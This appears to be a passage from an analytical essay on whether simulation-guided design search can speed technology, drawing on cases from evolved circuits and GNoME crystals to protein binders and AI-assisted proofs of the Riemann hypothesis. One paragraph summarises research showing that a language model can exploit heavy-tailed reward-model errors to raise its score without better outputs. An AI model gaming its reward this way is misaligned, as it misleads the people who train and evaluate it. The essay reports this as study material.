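A search can avoid simulator errors by testing every candidate in reality. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes such a search for an electronic circuit. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire by changing the chip's memory.

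The circuit had to distinguish a tone at 1,000 cycles a second from one at 10,000. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. He used a 10 × 10 block of cells in a corner of the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit.

The program kept a population of 50 circuits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. This took about five seconds per circuit. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant five volts whichever tone it received. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the best output looked almost perfect, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared. The run of 5,000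 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then worked out which cells mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, but the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. One was especially important, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

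A normal simulator for digital chips treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 and ignores such effects, so it would have scored this circuit as a failure. Simulator errors can therefore make a search miss good designs as well as choose bad ones. If many of the best designs depend on effects that simulators leave out, simulated search will never find them, no matter how much computation it uses.

Physical testing has its own problems. The circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved, and worked less well when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip. Measurement errors could also distort the search. Thompson had to correct the scoring formula because the voltage meter responded slightly differently to the two tones. Without the correction, circuits that simply connected the input to the output scored well enough for the search to get stuck on them.

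Speed is the greatest problem. At five seconds each, a million tests take 58 days and a trillion take about 158,000 years. Faster computers would not change this, because playing the tones took most of the time.

### Making the scores more reliable

The simplest way for defenders of simulated search to deal with bad scores is to discount them. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler used a Bayesian method, which pulls each estimate towards what was likely beforehand. In the bell-curve example, this means dividing each score by 1 + σ².

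If the simulator is equally unreliable for every design, discounting divides all the scores by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Engineers have more realistic expectations but build the same design. Discounting improves the choice only when the program can identify which designs' scores are least reliable. Suppose a conventional antenna scores 4 with an error of 0.5, and a strange one scores 6 with an error of 2. After discounting, their expected qualities are 3.2 and 1.2, so the conventional antenna is the better choice.

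Discounting unfamiliar designs is sensible, but a search that does so heavily enough to be safe will rarely produce the radical inventions that an explosion seems to need.

Keeping a search close to familiar designs may not even be safe. Companies often train language models with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A language model can leave almost all of its outputs unchanged and very occasionally produce one that the reward model scores far too highly. Its average score can then rise without limit while the drift penalty stays small and its outputs get no better. A search program that penalized each design separately would not have this particular loophole, but it would need a good estimate of the error for every design.

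When Lee interviewed him about nanotechnology, Bostrom suggested that a smarter designer would instead notice that the design space is huge and pick a structure that works whatever the uncertain quantities turn out to be. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. The ST5 team did a modest version of this when it scored antennas with random errors in their bends.

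This is a good reply to Lee, because a designer who can avoid the uncertain parts of physics doesn't need data about them. Lee did not dispute that machines could suggest new approaches, but he expected building and testing to remain most of the work. It is also unclear how often robust designs exist. A bridge can be built twice as strong as necessary, but a rocket built that way might be too heavy to reach orbit, and nobody knows how to make a drug that works regardless of how the liver processes it.

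The most dependable remedy is to build more than one design. If engineers search a million candidates with the bad simulator, whose error is 2, and build only the top scorer, its true quality averages 2.2. If they build the top hundred, measure them accurately and keep the best, its true quality averages about 4.0. If they still built only the top scorer, a million times more simulation would raise its average true quality only to 3.2. The measurements also show where the simulator is wrong, so engineers can correct it before the next search.

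A hundred physical tests therefore help more here than a millionfold increase in computing power. This supports the view that physical testing limits the pace of progress, but the amount of testing required looks manageable because the simulator has already ruled out 999,900 designs. How much the remaining hundred tests slow the search depends on whether each takes five seconds, as on Thompson's chip, or several years, as in a drug trial.

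### Learned surrogates

Surrogate models are the main hope for running accurate simulations with little computation. *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations* describes one trained on 206.7 million records of shaking from CyberShake's simulated earthquakes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. These estimates are useful for a search that discounts uncertain designs. *Large-Scale 3D Ground-Motion Synthesis* describes a neural network that generates the ground motion itself, trained on simulations of small and large earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

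Surrogates sometimes predict accurately well beyond the cases they learned from. *Cracking the Quantum Scaling Limit with Machine Learned Electron Densities* (2022) trained models to predict where the electrons are in clusters of water molecules. The results suggested that models trained on clusters of about 12 molecules could predict much larger clusters equally well. If this holds for the most accurate methods, chemists could run the slow calculations only on small clusters and avoid much of the steep rise in computing time for larger ones.

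The larger clusters were still made of water, though. A molecule in the middle of a large cluster presumably has much the same surroundings as one in a small cluster, so the model's training data already covered the relevant physics. Training on water would do little to help it predict how a platinum catalyst behaves.

A surrogate for steel beams could fail in the same way. If it were trained only on beams carrying light loads, it would learn that doubling the load doubles the bending, and it would predict the bending under other light loads very accurately. For a load ten times heavier, it would predict ten times the bending, although the real beam might have snapped. A search for the lightest possible beam would lead to designs that are close to snapping, where the surrogate has no training data.

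Engineers can limit the damage from the surrogate's errors by running the full simulator on the designs the surrogate scores highest and adding the results to its training data. The arithmetic is the same as for building the top hundred designs. If the surrogate has an error of 2 relative to the full simulator, checking its top hundred designs out of a million raises the full simulator's score for the chosen design from 2.2 to about 4.0.

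But a surrogate trained only on simulations also learns the simulator's mistakes. If CyberShake models the wrong rock under a city, all 206.7 million records can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the shaking there. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate won't reveal this error, because it measures how far the surrogate might be from the simulator, not how far the simulator is from the real ground motion. Training on real measurements would help, but people would have to collect them.

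## How searched designs have fared when built

The largest computational searches so far have looked for new crystals and proteins. Scientists have since made enough of them to show how often the predictions are correct and what slows progress after the computational stage.

### Two million crystals

GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, is a guided search for inorganic crystals, a class that includes magnets, superconductors and battery materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy and discarded the unpromising ones. Simulations based on density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, then checked the rest, and the team used the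 results to retrain the network for the next round.

GNoME searched for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases, but only 381,000 still counted as stable after the team also compared the new crystals with each other.

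By the sixth round, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the DFT check, up from under 6% at the start. This shows only that the network had learned to predict DFT well. For evidence from real crystals, Merchant and colleagues cite 736 predicted structures that other scientists had made independently. These matches show that the predictions can be right, although the scientists didn't need GNoME to make those crystals.

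DFT also has errors. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, analysed 139,541 GNoME crystals whose energies DeepMind had recalculated with a more elaborate version of DFT. The recalculation reversed the stability verdict for 13% of them, and the share ranged from 4% for some metal alloys to 31% for some oxides.

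Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, were much less impressed than DeepMind. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful. About 11% of the entries in DeepMind's main list contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium, that few people could ever use. The chemists also picked ten entries at random and could match every one to a known crystal structure.

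Cheetham and Seshadri's most important complaint is that the predictions ignore disorder. DFT models a crystal at absolute zero with every atom in a definite place, so it might predict a crystal with terbium in one set of positions and holmium in another. These two metals are so similar that in a hot furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a known material. Methods for simulating disorder exist, but Cheetham and Seshadri say these take too much computation to apply to hundreds of thousands of crystals. More computing power would therefore remove at least part of this error.

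### The A-Lab

On the same day as the GNoME paper, a group at Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making crystals. Its robots mix powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and the temperature. If a recipe fails, another program proposes a better one.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered materials that the A-Lab's software had misidentified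 as the targeted ordered versions.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and marked four results as inconclusive. The amended count, which includes partly disordered versions of the targets, is 36 confirmed successes out of 57.

The A-Lab showed that robots can make most of the compounds on a list without human help. But its main claim, that prediction and robots together had discovered dozens of new materials in under three weeks, was later discredited.

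Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, and 17 targets never formed. Reactions that were too slow explained 11 of these failures, while errors in the DFT calculations explained just three. Two of those 11 targets formed after people reground the powder by hand and heated it to a higher temperature, steps the robots were not set up to do.

### What chemists have made since

*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes how a French company, Altrove, tried to improve the odds by predicting which crystals a laboratory could make. The team began with 4.4 million simulated structures from GNoME and two other databases. Their model and practical filters reduced these to about 500, and people chose the final candidates with help from a language model that searched the web for earlier reports. The team tried to make 24 of them in experiments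 that took three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 matched their targets. Despite the web search, most of the seven were compounds that someone had already made, including the one from GNoME.

In the strictest test, from November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*) melted together the ingredients for 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. Eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in a close alternative. Three of the eight were already known, and three were entirely new compounds. Most of the other 26 came out disordered or separated into several materials.

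| Test | Attempted | Formed | New to science | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues | 17 days |
| Prein and colleagues | 24 | 7 | 1 | 3 days |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 | Minutes of melting, then a week of heating for some samples |

Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked for a way to tell good predictions from bad. Eleven of their targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, fell clearly on the stable side in one database, and kept their shape in a simulation of vibrating atoms. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 targets did. The team found this rule after seeing the results, so it will probably do worse on new targets, but it takes almost no extra work to apply.

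Knowledge of chemistry may help even more. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that searched only one well-understood family of compounds, in which each unit of the formula has 18 outer electrons. Its chemists tried to make 16 of the predicted compounds and succeeded with 15. Another group tried to make 15 predicted compounds of sulfur and selenium, in combinations of elements with no known compounds, and made none.

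Making a crystal is also only the first step towards using it. In *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026) report making a magnetic compound from GNoME's list, with the structure GNoME predicted. It stays magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin, about the same as iron. They study magnets without rare-earth elements partly because permanent magnets depend on scarce rare-earth ores, but this compound demagnetizes too easily to make a permanent magnet. GNoME had searched for stability, not magnetic performance.

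### Proteins that stick to a target

Protein design has gone much better. The usual task is to design a *binder*, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. Antibodies are natural binders, and many modern drugs are antibodies.

Early design software, such as Rosetta, used formulas from physics to score how well a binder and its target would fit together, according to the review *Protein engineering*. In 2022, a University of Washington team designed binders with Rosetta and tested tens of thousands for each target. Typically, well under 1% worked. Newer systems use models trained on known protein structures and need far fewer tests.

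Antibodies were especially hard to design from scratch. According to *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, the 2025 system Chai-2 designed 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. About 16% bound, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods, and half the targets got at least one binder. Going from the computer to laboratory results took less than two weeks. Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) reports binders for all 16 of its targets, with average success rates of 39% for one antibody format and 18% for another. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports binders for 9 of 18 targets, from at most 24 designs per target in each format.

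These figures come from the systems' own developers, who chose the targets. In March 2026, a team led by the chip company NVIDIA published a much larger comparison, *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2026). The team tested more than a million designs from several systems against 127 targets. Producing the designs took 140,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about 16 years on a single chip.

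NVIDIA's own system, Proteina-Complexa, found binders for 86 of the targets. But on the 75 targets where at least one system succeeded, only 2.45% of Proteina-Complexa's designs bound to their target and nothing else. The best rate for BoltzGen, a rival system, was 1.81%, and BindCraft's was about 1.3%.

Both rivals, BoltzGen and BindCraft, had looked far better in smaller tests. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* reports strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, from at most 15 designs per target. BindCraft's developers reported success rates of 10 to 100%, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. Proteina-Complexa had a 63.5% success rate in a separate project on one target.

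The gap probably has several causes. A small project can carefully pick its few best designs, and the large comparison did not count designs that also stuck to other proteins. *ProtDBench* warns that studies define success so differently that nobody can compare their results fairly. A safe conclusion is that learned models have raised success rates by a factor of ten or more, but that the highest rates don't apply to every target.

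Some protein targets are still hard to bind. An earlier project tested 30 designs against GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, without success. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a second attempt, in which an AI agent guided the creation of 1,000 designs. The team tested 89 of them, and six bound well.

In the large comparison, 126 of the 127 targets also bound at least one protein that Proteina-Complexa had designed for a different target. No simulator had predicted this. Physical screening on this scale is itself a search, because it finds binding that the designers weren't looking for.

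Designed proteins are the best evidence that guided search can produce things that work. But the models learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 200,000 structures that biologists have measured since the 1970s. Crystal designers have a large archive too, but it contains little information about which recipes fail. And a protein that binds its target still has to go through years of trials in people before it can become a drug.

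### A rocket engine from a program

The closest thing so far to the rocket engines in Skunkworks comes from LEAP 71, a company in Dubai. In June 2024 it fired an engine that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and produces about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift half a tonne. A program called Noyron generated the whole design, and a contractor 3D-printed it in copper. The company says that going from the final specification to manufacturing took less than two weeks, and that the engine worked on its first test. In December 2024 it fired a second engine, an aerospike, which is a shape that is hard to cool, and that engine also worked the first time.

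This record is remarkable, but it involved very little brute-force search. LEAP 71's engineers wrote down how to design an engine, including the formulas for heat flow, the rules for laying out cooling channels and the limits of the printer. Given a thrust and a fuel, Noyron works through these rules to produce a design, rather than trying a million engines and keeping the best, as Skunkworks would. The engineers also feed the results of each test back into the program.

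An engine that works on its first test is therefore good evidence for encoded knowledge. Rocket engineers have been measuring heat flow in engines for about eighty years, and Noyron makes that knowledge quick to reuse. Both engines were also small thrust chambers. They lacked the turbopumps that a large rocket needs, which have caused a lot of trouble in engine development.

### Ten tests in a row

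When each physical test depends on the result of the one before, the tests can't overlap. A project that needs *n* such tests, each taking time *t*, will take at least *n* × *t*, however fast the computers are.

Suppose a new product needs ten tests in a row, and engineers spend a month before each one working out what to try.

| | Tests take a month | Tests take a day |
|---|---|---|
| A month of design before each test | 20 months | 10 months and 10 days |
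| Instant design | 10 months | 10 days |

Unlimited computation makes the project with month-long tests twice as fast, and the project with day-long tests about 31 times as fast. Abundant computation therefore helps most where testing is already quick, as with protein binding tests, and least where it is slow, as with drug trials.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of rounds by running tests side by side. Suppose they need to find the right one of 1,024 settings, and each test shows whether a setting is too high or too low. Testing one at a time, they can halve the range with each test and finish in ten rounds. Testing 31 samples at once, they can narrow the range to 32 settings in the first round and find the right one in the second. This works well for small samples in a furnace, but few companies could afford to launch 31 large rockets at once.

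The lower bound also affects whether growth can be explosive. Suppose each project took ten tests and doubled a product's performance. Month-long tests would allow 1.2 doublings a year, and day-long tests about 36. Growth would be steady at either rate, and would become explosive only if the tests kept getting shorter or fewer or the gains kept getting bigger.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) shows why the rounds often have to come one after another. Over three rounds of laboratory tests, AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target, for the protein myoglobin. In the first round, 10.2% of the designs appeared to bind. The rate fell to 3.7% in the second, as extra tests ruled out strands that were sticking to the laboratory materials instead of the protein, then rose to 33.5% in the third. The agents did better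 with this feedback than existing prediction software did without it.

### Faster laboratories

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the tests. The A-Lab ran its 353 recipes at about 21 a day. According to the survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a robotic system called Rainbow made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while tuning their brightness and color. It then scaled up production 30-fold. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a second laboratory that the A-Lab's builders have added, where an AI agent plans experiments on materials that air would ruin. These include battery materials that the original robots could not handle.

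Robots save the most time where people cause the delay, because they can work at night and don't have to wait for a colleague to be available. But they can't make atoms move faster. Di Gianluca and colleagues kept one alloy at 1,000°C for a week, and two of its metals had still not settled into their predicted positions. They can't be sure whether the ordered crystal is impossible or just needs longer. Using a robot would not have shortened that week or resolved the uncertainty.

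Automation can also shift the delay to interpreting the results. Leeman and colleagues concluded that software could not yet reliably interpret X-ray data, and experts took months to work out what 17 days of robotic work had produced. AI may fix this fairly soon. Di Gianluca and colleagues used versions of Anthropic's model Claude to help analyse their X-ray data, though people made the final decisions.

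The people who build these laboratories agree with the skeptics that intelligence alone is not enough. Liam Fedus, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, came up with the idea for Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025. In its founding announcement, the company argued that intelligence is necessary, but that an idea becomes knowledge only once someone has checked it against reality. The internet holds a limited amount of text, whereas experiments can keep producing new data. Experiments also provide data on failures, which scientists rarely publish and which a model needs to learn what doesn't work.

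Reed makes almost the same diagnosis in *The Goodhart Singularity*, but expects real-world testing to remain slow. Periodic Labs is betting that robots can make it fast. The evidence so far supports that bet for small samples that take hours to make and measure, but has little bearing on engines, factories or patients.

### Tests that simulation has removed

People who expect an explosion can reply that better simulators will make most tests unnecessary, as they already have for aircraft wings. When Boeing developed the 767, around 1980, its engineers tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels. For the 787, about 25 years later, they tested 11, because they had already ruled out most of the bad designs by simulating airflow.

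Binder design has cut physical tests even more, from tens of thousands per target to a few dozen. Cheaper computation would presumably reduce testing further in both fields, and better models certainly would. Anyone who assumes that the number of tests is fixed will underestimate how fast technology could develop.

Even so, going from 77 tests to 11 makes testing at most seven times faster, and this took a quarter of a century, during which the number of transistors on a chip grew several thousandfold. Boeing's engineers also had unusually favorable conditions. They knew the equations for airflow, they had decades of wind-tunnel data to check their simulators against, and the new wings were similar to the old ones. A search that proposed radically new aircraft would lose the advantage of similarity, and high simulator scores are least reliable for unfamiliar designs.

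Some tests are also meant to convince other people. After the simulations and wind-tunnel work, Boeing flew six 787s for about 20 months before regulators allowed the aircraft to carry passengers.

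## Whether progress can continue on designs nobody understands

People already rely on things that no one person fully understands. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a modern airliner, which takes millions of hours of engineering work, too much for any single engineer to check. But each part of an airliner has engineers who understand it and can explain it to the people working on the next part. A design produced by a search may have no such engineers. It might still work, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can improve it or build on it without knowing why it works.

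### What understanding saves

Someone who understands a field can skip most of the design space. For example, the chemists who kept to one well-understood family of crystals made nearly all of their targets.

Understanding also carries over to new problems. An engineer who has a good antenna and wants one for twice the frequency can usually get it by halving every dimension, because the equations of electromagnetism work the same way at both sizes. A program that has only recorded that a particular bent wire scored well has to search again.

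Whether growth is explosive could depend on how much carries over from one design problem to the next. Suppose a program solves design problems one after another on the same computer, and the first takes a month. The table gives the total time in three cases: nothing carries over, the time per problem falls by 20% whenever the number of solved problems doubles (a common pattern in manufacturing), or each solution makes every later problem 1% quicker.

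| Problems solved | Nothing carries over | 20% quicker per doubling | 1% quicker per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 100 months | 33 months | 63 months |
| 1,000 | 1,000 months | 159 months | just under 100 months |
| 10,000 | 10,000 months | 760 months | just under 100 months |

In the last column, the program finishes any number of problems within 100 months, which is a finite-time singularity. This can't happen in practice because each problem takes a minimum amount of time. Under the more realistic manufacturing pattern, the program keeps getting faster but its percentage growth rate falls, so a little carry-over is not enough for an explosion on a fixed computer.

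Understanding also lets people combine parts without testing every combination. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five components from a catalogue of 1,000. If each component behaves as its data sheet describes, engineers need only a thousand tests, one per component, and can calculate how the combinations will behave. Nobody could write a useful data sheet for a piece of Thompson's evolved circuit, because some of its cells influenced others without any wire between them.

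### Detectors and radio chips

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better detector layouts.

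One laser, two light sensors and four mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in about 3,000 layouts. With ten mirrors or beam splitters there are more than 100 million, and each layout has its own reflectivities and distances to set. Krenn and colleagues made a template, a grid of beam splitters with four mirrors around each, so that they didn't have to try the layouts one by one. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a gradient-based search could move smoothly from one layout to another. The program ran a thousand searches at a time, returned most often to the better designs, and deleted parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

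The team compared the program's layouts with Voyager, a human design for the next generation of LIGO. To make the comparison fair, the team first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. The program still found 59 layouts that did better.

| Target | Frequencies | Better layouts | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
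| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

These are peak gains. Averaged over the range, the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, while the best design for neutron stars is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the sensitivity can detect the same source 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers about 69 times as much space.

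Krenn and colleagues explain three of the 59 in detail. The general-purpose design filters its light much as physicists had already proposed. The supernova design was more surprising. It bounces light between ten-gram mirrors, which the beam can push, and this amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The team recognized this as a new version of a known effect, the optical spring. The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity. The other 56 are in a public collection for anyone to work on.

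Explaining the supernova result made it more useful, because physicists can now try the light mirrors in other detectors. But the program came up with the idea itself. Its scores typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped when it found a new strategy, so new strategies don't always need to come from people.

People still had to notice what the simulation left out. Krenn and colleagues calculated that heat in the mirror coatings of the simplified designs would cause unacceptably high noise, so they raised the minimum length of the light paths from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again. Earlier, when they scored designs at too few frequencies, the program had found layouts that were sensitive at those frequencies and useless in between. Nobody has built any of the 59 designs, so their gains remain predictions.

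Engineers have built some of the radio chips designed by Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton. As described in *Nature Communications* in 2024, the group trained a neural network to predict how a metal pattern of any shape would handle very high-frequency signals, then had a program search for patterns with the desired behavior. Engineers normally start from a familiar shape and adjust it, which can take weeks, while the program produces a design in minutes. Some of the results look random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He has also said that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes.

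An engineer who can't explain a design will find it hard to adapt by hand, but that hardly matters if the program can produce another one in minutes. Where the simulator is reliable and the search takes little compute, running a new search can recover some of the effort that understanding would have saved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a cleaner test because it has no simulator whose errors a search could exploit. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If progress without human understanding is possible anywhere, it should be possible in mathematics.

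On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

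A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. The volunteers added that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians were now certain that the hypothesis was true but had hardly any idea why.

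The full proof was not brute force, though. The hypothesis is about the infinitely many points where a particular function equals zero. It is true if all of them, apart from one well-understood set, lie on a single line. A week earlier, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, had drawn attention to a project that checked the hypothesis in Lean up to a height of 10⁸, which covers about 248 million of these points. The check needed 240,000 processor-hours and 240 million lines of code, 14 times as much code as the full proof. More computation would extend the check but could never cover all of the infinitely many points.

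The full proof drew on a great deal of understanding. In a first impression posted the same day, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. People developed these deep theories over decades. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone.

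Shortening the proof has been much quicker than making it clear. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computers at the University of Waterloo checked both versions and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Its second draft, from 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

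It is too early to tell how long the explanation will take. But the search took a lot of understanding to run, and it still did not require people to understand the design it produced. Skeptics of an explosion tend to treat these two kinds of understanding as one.

### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

An earlier result from Alpöge, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture announced on 20 July 2026, was easier to explain. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an AI model, with work leading to the answer.

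The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn, say, three numbers into three others. According to the conjecture, if different inputs always give different outputs when they are close enough together, then different inputs give different outputs however far apart they are. The counterexample meets the condition for nearby inputs, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output.

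Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but finding it is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao calculated that about 1,300 terms have to cancel. A general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients, so Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find a solution. The counterexample's coefficients are whole numbers no larger than 12, but three polynomials of this size have 360 coefficients. If each could be any whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ possible combinations, so even a trillionfold increase in computing power would make no noticeable difference to a random search.

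Tao's explanation makes the counterexample much less surprising. The product of a linear expression and a quadratic one is cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear expression, so three different starting pairs give the same product. But if the two original expressions have no root in common, it remains clear after a slight change to the cubic which root belongs to which expression. Multiplication therefore already behaves as a counterexample should.

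The remaining step is to describe a suitable set of pairs using just three freely chosen numbers. One special choice makes this possible. Tao could confirm by calculation that it works, but he had no completely satisfying geometric explanation.

With this explanation, a mathematician who wants another counterexample could start from other kinds of multiplication instead of searching through 10⁵⁰³ possibilities. Tao posted it only a day after the announcement, building on a geometric explanation that others had already found. A design can therefore look inexplicable even though it has a simple structure. It isn't clear how much of that structure Fable used to find the counterexample, so we can't tell from this case whether the machine understood it first.

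### Solving problems as a proxy

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then simplify, teach and apply elsewhere. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

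In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the first without the second, so a logical proof is no longer a reliable proxy for understanding. Incompletely proven ideas also hold mathematics back. When William Thurston published a major insight about three-dimensional shapes without complete proofs, critics complained that it had become a roadblock for other researchers.

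Some mathematicians don't share the medallists' worry. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage tells students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that understanding is the goal, but also welcomes the Riemann proof and looks forward to people coming to understand it together.

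The declaration is a strong argument about the purpose of mathematics but a weaker one about how fast it can progress. If missing ideas were going to slow AI systems, later problems should become harder for them, but so far the results have come faster, though this may not last. The medallists point out that AI systems build on a vast body of human work, and if they never add ideas of their own, they will eventually use up the existing ones, as the Barbados breeders did with their first stock of sugarcane.

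Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to build on something nobody understands. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a theorem's proof, anyone can use the theorem in another proof without reading the first one, because the theorem's statement contains everything they need to use it. Engineers have nothing as reliable, because testing a part shows only how it behaves under the conditions they tested.

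Exact checking doesn't carry over to physical things either. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, another mathematician, used AI heavily in a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Tao, the proof starts from an approximate solution found numerically, then uses theory to show that an exact one exists close by. This is an impressive way to make a computer calculation trustworthy, but it only establishes a fact about the equations. Two months earlier, Tao (2026) had noted that settling this question would not radically change how anyone models the weather, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do.

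Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming lesson from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, many technologies can't be definitely tested, or take years to test.

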